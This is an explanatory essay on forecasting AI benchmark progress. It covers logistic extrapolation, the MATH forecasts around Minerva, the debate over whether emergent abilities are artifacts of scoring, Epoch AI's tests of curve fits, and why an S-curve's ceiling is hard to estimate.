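A forecaster can also fit a curve to past scores and extend it to the next release, which works reasonably well over short periods. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared ways of predicting the next period's benchmark results from earlier ones. Assuming that the latest result would repeat gave an average error about a fifth smaller on monthly data, and a third smaller on yearly data, than using the average of all past results. On the monthly data, every method that followed the trend, including a straight line, did even better. But a line that predicts next month's scores well can be badly wrong about next year's, especially if scores have just jumped.

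### Why a percentage needs a bounded curve

A rising straight line eventually passes 100 per cent, which no score can do. To avoid this, forecasters convert each score s, written as a fraction, to its logit:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

The logit is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50 per cent has a logit of 0, 73 per cent has a logit of about 1, 88 per cent about 2 and 95 per cent about 3. On this scale, going from 88 to 95 per cent is as large a step as going from 50 to 73. The forecaster fits a straight line to the logits and converts it back to percentages, which gives a logistic curve:

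s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time, and the past scores determine a and b. The S-shaped curve rises slowly near zero, fastest at 50 per cent, and then more and more slowly towards 100.

The useful range of a test's scores may be narrower than 0 to 100 per cent. Guessing scores 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so a model that scores 40 per cent has covered only a fifth of the distance from 25 to 100. Faulty questions lower the maximum. If they limit a perfect model to 90 per cent, a model that scores 88 can gain only 2 more points, but a logistic curve that levels off at 100 would still predict a rise to about 95.

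### The MATH scores before and after the jump

*AI Forecasting One Year In* reports that the best score on MATH was 6.9 per cent in August 2021 and 50.3 per cent on 30 June 2022. Suppose someone had used these two scores to forecast the score for 30 June 2023.

From the middle of August, the score had risen by 43.4 points in ten and a half months, or about 4.1 points a month. Another twelve months at that rate would take it to almost 100 per cent, and it would pass 100 within days. In logits, the score had risen from −2.60 to 0.01, or about 0.25 a month. Another year at that rate would take it to 3.0, which is 95 per cent.

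The score of 6.9 per cent was already several months old in August, and a forecaster who counts from March gets lower figures.

| Date used for the 6.9% score | Straight line to June 2023 | Logistic curve to June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2021 | About 100% | 95% |
| 5 March 2021 | 83% | 88% |

The actual result was 69.6 per cent. The logistic curve's forecast was not impossible, but it was still 18 to 25 points too high. The extrapolation wrongly treated the jump as a steady rate, when much of it came from one-off changes in Google's Minerva, such as choosing an answer by a vote among many attempts. A fit to two points cannot reveal this error, because any curve with two adjustable parameters passes through both exactly.

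Extrapolating from the scores before the jump, rather than including it and forecasting far too high, would have given a forecast that was far too low. The best score did not change between March and August 2021, so the trend pointed to about 7 per cent for June 2022. The actual result was 43 points higher.

Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the forecasting contest, did the second calculation in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He counted from March, used a monthly gain slightly larger than the dates imply, and got 85.1 per cent. But on other benchmarks he had looked at, a huge early gain was usually followed by slower ones, so he guessed that progress on MATH would continue at 60 per cent of its earlier pace, which gave 71 per cent. After considering possible technical improvements and the Metaculus crowd's forecast, he settled on a final middle estimate of 73 per cent.

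The correction for a slowdown made this forecast much better than the plain curve, but Steinhardt chose the 60 per cent figure by judgement. A guess of 40 per cent would have given 64, and 80 would have given 78. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* mentions that the paper behind the official result of 69.6 per cent also contained a method that added about 10 points, but the contest's rules excluded that method because of its training data. Even with those points, the score would have been below every figure in the table.

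The same exercise with a logistic curve and the scores for 2022 and 2023 would have given 84 per cent for June 2024. The best score passed 90 per cent during 2024, so this time the curve was probably too low.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Extrapolation would be even harder if models acquired some abilities abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that extrapolating from the scores of smaller models could not predict such abilities.

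Arithmetic was one of their main examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero while the computing power used to train them rose by several orders of magnitude. Scores then jumped in the version with 13 billion parameters, whose training took about 2 × 10²² calculations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ before their scores jumped. Sums with four or five digits became possible only with the largest GPT-3.

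Wei and colleagues also described how GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without that change, after training with about eight times as much computing power. Written working also helped only large models, which may be why it lowered scores on MATH in 2021 and raised them a year later.

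Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued instead that the scoring makes steady progress look sudden. If errors are independent, they compound from digit to digit, so equal gains in accuracy per digit produce very unequal gains in accuracy on five-digit answers.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answer right |
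|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls by one in every row, while exact-match accuracy stays near zero and then shoots up.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. With exact-match scoring, the ability to solve problems with four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. The researchers then scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

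They also gave the models many more problems. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will probably score zero on a test of 100 sums, just like a model that can't add at all. On the larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance.

The same explanation fitted many other tasks. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 per cent of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a sudden jump in the scores of image-recognition models by giving credit only when a model got several images in a row right.

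Multiple-choice tests are more disputed. Wei and colleagues had already called all-or-nothing scoring at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because they also occurred where the model only had to choose an option. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit until it assigns the highest probability to the right option. They rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

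But a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) pointed out. Suppose that on every question, one model gives option A a probability of 70 per cent and the other three options 10 per cent each, while another model gives each option 25 per cent. If the right answers are spread evenly among the options, their Brier scores are 1.02 and 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model appears to be an improvement, though neither model uses the question.

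The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) noted that jumps remain in some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French. In October 2026, another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still described the suddenness of such gains as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that the reported sudden gains might come from how researchers had measured them, not that sudden gains were impossible.

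For long sums, the practical advice is to extrapolate accuracy per digit and calculate the exact-match score from it. This can also fail, because errors are not independent. A model that always gets the fourth digit of an eight-digit answer wrong and the other seven right has an accuracy per digit of 87.5 per cent. The compounding-error formula would predict that 34 per cent of its answers are completely right, when in fact none are. GPT-3.5's mistakes with badly grouped numbers were close to this pattern.

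The dispute concerns models of one family that differ mainly in size, whereas successive releases of a chatbot also differ in their training, tools and use of written working. It therefore leaves open whether past releases can be used to predict the next one. Giving partial credit might have revealed some hidden progress on MATH before Minerva, but it could not have shown that Google was about to combine several new methods.

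### Eight curves tested on later scores

A curve's close fit to old scores is weak evidence that it will forecast well, so a fair test must use scores it was not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight types of curve this way on four measures of progress. The researchers fitted each curve to the scores up to a certain date and measured its errors on later scores, mainly those from the next six months. They then added one more result and repeated the process.

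One of the measures was a mathematics index that combined the hardest level of MATH, FrontierMath and several sets of contest problems. To put these on one scale, Epoch AI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question, using the formula

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The number a describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Ability has no upper limit, so the index can keep rising after models have nearly reached the maximum on the easier benchmarks, as long as there are harder questions and some models have answered both kinds.

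The mathematics index, Epoch AI's general capabilities index and METR's measure of how long a task models can complete (on a logarithmic scale) all showed faster progress than a single straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. The best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump, and their line was also two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also forecast well, so the data could not establish an exact growth rate.

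The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 programming tasks, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that these conditions differ from those developers had recently trained models for. The measure also covered only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so it might have missed a change of pace.

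The test was fairer than most, but the researchers chose the eight curves with hindsight. The winning pair of lines includes a separate line for reasoning models, which a forecaster in early 2024 had no reason to draw. None of the eight curves levels off. The slowest is a straight line, although two of the others could bend to a gentler slope. The results are therefore good evidence that progress had sped up by early 2026, but they don't show that it will avoid a plateau.

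Epoch AI also warned that the three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Their acceleration is weak evidence about progress in writing.

### Why the ceiling is hard to see

If progress follows an S-shaped curve, early data rarely show where it will level off, because the lower part of an S-curve looks almost the same whatever its ceiling. The table compares two logistic curves that both start at 1 and almost double every year at first. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

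| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |

After three years, the curves differ by about 6 per cent, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. After ten years, one is more than five times as high as the other.

According to *Forecasting* (2020), some researchers don't trust any estimate of the ceiling until the curve has passed its midpoint. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) discusses a looser rule, that forecasts become reliable once growth has reached a third of the ceiling. But a forecaster needs to know the ceiling to apply this rule, and the work that proposed it had badly underestimated some ceilings. A logistic curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling, but real growth may slow down less symmetrically, so its midpoint can be elsewhere.

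Two teams can fit S-curves to similar data and get very different forecasts. When METR fitted one to its task lengths, it found that growth would start to slow only in the distant future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to METR's results for 15 leading models and put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so their fit implied that task lengths would never more than double from that day's level.

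Part of the disagreement may come from how the teams measured error. METR fitted its main trend to the logarithms of the task lengths, so a 50 per cent error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the lengths themselves, so a 50 per cent error is one minute for a model that manages two-minute tasks and one hour for a model that manages two-hour tasks. Squaring the errors makes the second count 3,600 times as much as the first, so the few newest models largely determine the curve.

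Ge and colleagues also multiplied two S-curves together, one for the basic model and one for reasoning. The first reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. The combined curve gave much the same forecasts as METR's exponential curve until about July 2026, then levelled off. The researchers acknowledged that they could not choose between the combined curve and the exponential from data alone, and that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

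In a comparison published two months later, Epoch AI found acceleration in the same measure, which counts against a turning point in mid-2025. But like Ge and colleagues, Epoch AI attributed the recent gains to reasoning models. A curve fitted to past scores cannot show whether the gains from reasoning will run out before another new method arrives, which remains in dispute.

Benchmarks scored in percentages are easier to fit a curve to because their ceiling is known to be 100 or slightly less, but that is the ceiling of the test, not of the models.

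### Dates, computing power and releases

The forecaster also has to choose a horizontal axis. Calendar dates are the simplest choice. A curve plotted against dates combines the effects of money, computing power, data and new methods, so extending it assumes that together they will keep producing gains at the same pace.

Computing power is closer to a cause of improvement. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) related the computing power used in training to the best scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. An S-shaped curve fitted the leading commercial models about as well as a more flexible one. But the analysis could include only models whose computing power was known. A forecaster who uses this method must also predict how much computing power the next release will use. New methods can also shift the curve. Wei and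 colleagues noted that better data might let smaller models acquire the same abilities.

Releases don't all bring the same amount of improvement, even though counting by release seems to fit the question people ask. If the best score rises by 12 points a year, a company that releases one model a year gains 12 points per release, and a company that releases four gains an average of three. Someone who applied the first company's gain per release to the second would expect a gain of 48 points in a year.

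Even models released in the same week can score very differently. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI recorded 6 to 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, released on 5 August 2025, and 25 per cent for GPT-5, released two days later. Many published trends avoid this scatter by including only models that set a new record. Such a series can never fall, so it is useful for forecasting the best score available on a given date but tends to overestimate how well any particular new release will do.

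Epoch AI ran its 2026 comparison separately on record-setting models, main numbered releases and two kinds of daily series. In one daily series, it filled in the days between records with a straight line so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same each time, so the choice of models is less likely to have produced them.

Another approach is to predict the size of the next improvement. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* found a regular pattern in the improvements to record times in speedrunning, in which players try to finish video games as fast as possible. Machine-learning benchmarks had too little long-run data to confirm the same pattern, but the method still predicted their scores better than assuming that scores would not change.

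### What a usable series needs

Before fitting a curve, a forecaster should check that every release was given the same questions, marked the same way, and allowed the same written working and tools. The scores should be well away from both ends of the scale, and several should date from after the last major change of method. Epoch AI required at least four or five points before it fitted any curve. The rule for including releases should stay the same. The chosen curve should already have predicted some later releases better than an assumption of no change did.

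| Condition | Arithmetic | Problem solving | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test and setting | Easy to arrange, but seldom done | Partly, through indexes that link benchmarks | Not beyond GPT-4 for expert readers' judgements |
| Scores away from the ends | Yes for long sums answered at once; no for everyday sums with code | For a year or two on each benchmark | Yes, when expert readers judge |
| Several results since the last change of method | Few | Yes, for reasoning models | No |
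| Same rule for including releases | Easy to arrange | Yes, in Epoch AI's index | No long enough series |
| Curve tested on later releases | Not in the studies of sums described earlier | Yes, over about six months | No |

To forecast arithmetic, it would be best to give every release the same long sums, without written working or tools, and record accuracy for each digit position as well as for whole answers. Redwood Research's measurements of answers without written working are the closest to such a series, though they cover easy mathematics problems, not just sums. A forecaster can't use them to predict how often a chatbot with a code tool will get an invoice right.

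Problem solving comes closest to meeting the conditions, as long as the forecaster uses a combined index. FrontierMath Tier 4 alone no longer meets them because it is saturated. A forecast from the index is reasonable up to about six months ahead, the main period Epoch AI tested.

The best available pair of scores for prose comes from the expert judges of short stories described earlier. GPT-3.5's stories passed 8.7 per cent of the tests and GPT-4's passed 27.9 per cent. If every generation is an equal step, a straight line predicts 47 per cent for the next one and a logistic curve predicts 61 per cent. Both curves fit the two scores perfectly, and the studies described earlier don't include a repeat of the test with GPT-5 that could show which forecast was closer.
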